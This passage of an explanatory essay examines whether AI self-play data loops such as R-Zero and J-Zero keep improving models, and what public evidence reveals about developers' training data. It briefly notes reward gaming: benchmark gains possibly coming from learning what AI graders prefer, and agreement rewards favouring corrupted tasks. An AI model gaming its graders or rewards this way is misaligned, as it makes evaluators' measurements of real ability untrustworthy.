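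Tasks can also look more varied than they are, according to *R-Diverse* (2026). Training systems often compare new tasks only with others in the same batch, so old ones return in later rounds. They also compare wording, so fifty problems that are worded differently may all exercise the same skill.

Outside material helps a data loop keep improving. *SPADE* (2026) notes that PasoDoble, which bases its tasks on a store of pretraining text, kept improving beyond the point where R-Zero stopped. But a loop that needs fresh documents can improve only as long as it gets documents containing something the model hasn't already learned.

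### Does checking keep pace?

In R-Zero, the model supplies its own answer key. Huang and colleagues made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round works as follows:

1. The Challenger trains to write problems on which about half of the Solver's answers agree.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
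3. The Solver's most common answer becomes the official answer. Only problems where three to seven of the ten answers match it stay in the training set.
4. The Solver trains on those problems.

The loop selects problems that are hard for the Solver, and the Solver's majority answer is least reliable on those problems. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the majority answers used as the official ones were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then got sharply worse, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

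Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. In a separate check, the small model started to decline when 71% of its official answers were right, while the larger one was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues also suspect a form of model collapse. The lead researcher acknowledged to VentureBeat that stable long-term improvement was still a fundamental problem for this approach.

A filter on the generated tasks may matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that removing the filter led to irreversible collapse under every reward design it tested. Rewarding agreement among a model's answers was especially risky because, once a model settles on a wrong answer, its answers agree most easily on ambiguous tasks. Corrupted tasks could then earn more reward than clean ones.

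The strongest evidence against an early plateau comes from Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, who added a judge that scores answers and trains alongside the other two models. The judge learns from pairs in which one answer ought to be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from separately solved parts should beat one written in a single attempt. These are the points at which gains stopped:

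| Method | Parameters | Source of the reward | Last round with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, one model in both roles | 4 billion | Majority vote | 1 |
| R-Zero | 0.6 billion | Majority vote | 1 |
| R-Zero | 4 billion | Majority vote | 3, or 2 when Chu and colleagues ran it |
| J-Zero, judge frozen | 4 billion | Fixed judge | About 3 |
| J-Zero, judge trained | 4 billion | Improving judge | Still rising at 10 |

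J-Zero's loop was not entirely closed, because its judge started as an existing model that already scored answers by human preference. Its assumption that assembled answers were better also failed at first. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of pairs in the first round, though the figure later reached 70% to 80%.

Each round also involves far less training than a generation of commercial models. J-Zero's Solver trains for 15 steps per round, or 150 steps over ten rounds, while DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model ran for more than 10,000 steps. J-Zero suggests that an improving judge can postpone a plateau in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but its ten rounds are weak evidence about what would happen over ten generations of GPT.

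### Do the gains reach tasks without a verifier?

R-Zero trained its 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, yet the model's average on broader reasoning tests rose from 26.3% to 31.2%. This shows transfer beyond mathematics, but those tests also have definite answers. When Chu and colleagues tested R-Zero, it gained 3.1 points on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, compared with 4.7 on tasks with checkable answers.

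J-Zero gained 11.2 points on the same open-ended tasks. About two-thirds of that came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6 to 29. The score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 0.9 to only 2.2. AI models grade these benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from learning what AI graders prefer.

Self-play has produced narrow success before. A reader of Hoogland's post gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, whose success didn't imply that the same methods would lead to general ability. Language models start with much broader knowledge, so their gains may carry over to more tasks, and R-Zero's results suggest that they do somewhat.

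### Why early results can't settle the question

Suppose a developer reports that its loop raised a model's score by 10 points in the first round. The gains might then stay constant, shrink by 20% each round or grow by 20% each round:

| Total gain after | Shrinking (10, 8, 6.4...) | Constant (10, 10, 10...) | Growing (10, 12, 14.4...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 rounds | 18 | 20 | 22 |
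| 3 rounds | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 5 rounds | 34 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 rounds | 45 | 100 | 260 |
| Limit | 50 | None | None |

After two rounds, the shrinking and constant series are only 2 points apart, although the shrinking series can never total more than 50 points (10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50). If each score is uncertain by 3 points, as with the best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nobody could tell the two series apart from a 2-point gap. Even after three rounds, the gap would be less than 6 points.

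A percentage score can't rise above 100, so a model that keeps improving steadily may appear to level off. Rounds may also take longer as the problems get harder. If three rounds each add 10 points but take 3, 6 and 12 months, progress slows from 3.3 points a month to 0.8.

### The capability trend and its causes

A compounding loop at the leading developers should eventually speed up progress overall. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. Between June and November 2026, the record rose 11.5 points, from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 to Claude Fable 5.2's 174, which is about twice the trend rate.

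People who expect compounding can reasonably count this as evidence for their view. The 14-point trend also starts in the month OpenAI released o1, the model at the centre of Branwen's argument. But o1 marked the start of large-scale reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could raise scores without any compounding.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning, all on the same base model, GPT-4o (*RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis). This is some of the best evidence that a model can improve a lot by learning from its own attempts. But people built or bought many of the tasks, and the compute also grew, so the gains don't show that each model's data was better than the previous model's.

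Revenue growth could also explain faster progress. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They describe a different feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for the compute to build still better AI. That loop could accelerate progress even if generated data never improved. Developers have also improved their training methods and now use AI to write code and help with research.

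The total gain can't show how much each cause contributed. If a model gains 14 points in a year, 8 might come from compute, 5 from methods and 1 from generated data, but a split of 4, 4 and 6 would produce the same gain. The causes also depend on one another, since generating and checking data takes compute.

The same problem arises with a single model. Cursor, which helped train Grok 4.7, describes it as having a larger base than Grok 4.6 and a longer training run on harder tasks that take hours. If its score is higher, readers can't tell which of these changes produced the gain.

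A developer could test for compounding by training identical models on data generated by successive models, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using the same compute and methods. If each new generation's data improved the trained model by more than the previous generation's had, the loop would be accelerating. No leading developer is known to have published such a test.

### What other data sources reveal

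Data from people and businesses can show more clearly what a developer is working on. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor on trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with Cursor's coding tool. It also used reinforcement learning on tasks in software engineering, data science, finance and law. For Grok 4.6, xAI lists anonymised records of Cursor users' work among the additional training data. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that the company was aiming for a better coding agent.

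The forecaster couldn't tell how good the agent would be, and the data can make the agent's ability harder to measure. Cursor withdrew Grok 4.5's score on Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, after finding that a copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data.

Purchased training environments are another clue. An environment is a simulation, such as a copy of a shopping website, where a model attempts tasks and is scored. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. A copied website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for users. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million. Anthropic was buying mainly for coding and computer use, with growing interest in biology.

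Producing usable tasks for coding environments takes a lot of work. One public project began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human fix, all such tests passed afterwards, and the task met other requirements. About 5% remained, or 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. These numbers measure how much practice material a developer has, but not how much of it a model can solve.

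Buying training tasks is also ambiguous evidence of a model's ability. A developer may buy accounting tasks because its model is bad at accounting, or because the model has become good enough to learn from difficult ones. A model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from it through reinforcement learning, so buying tasks that take hours is weak evidence that the model can already complete some of them.

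An outsider can learn less from licensed text. A developer might sign a contract with a medical publisher because it is interested in medicine, or to avoid a copyright dispute. In their EU summaries, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all report using licensed, public, user and synthetic data, so these broad categories don't distinguish one developer's plans from another's.

Plans to acquire data are weaker evidence than data already used. In August, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that SpaceX's plan to train Grok on its internal data extends to employees' own work, which could point to an interest in engineering skills. A month later, *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had discussed buying customer records from defunct startups. Such records might help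 a model learn office work, but in Europe a failed company can't sell data it never had the right to sell, so SpaceX may not be able to use all the data it wants.
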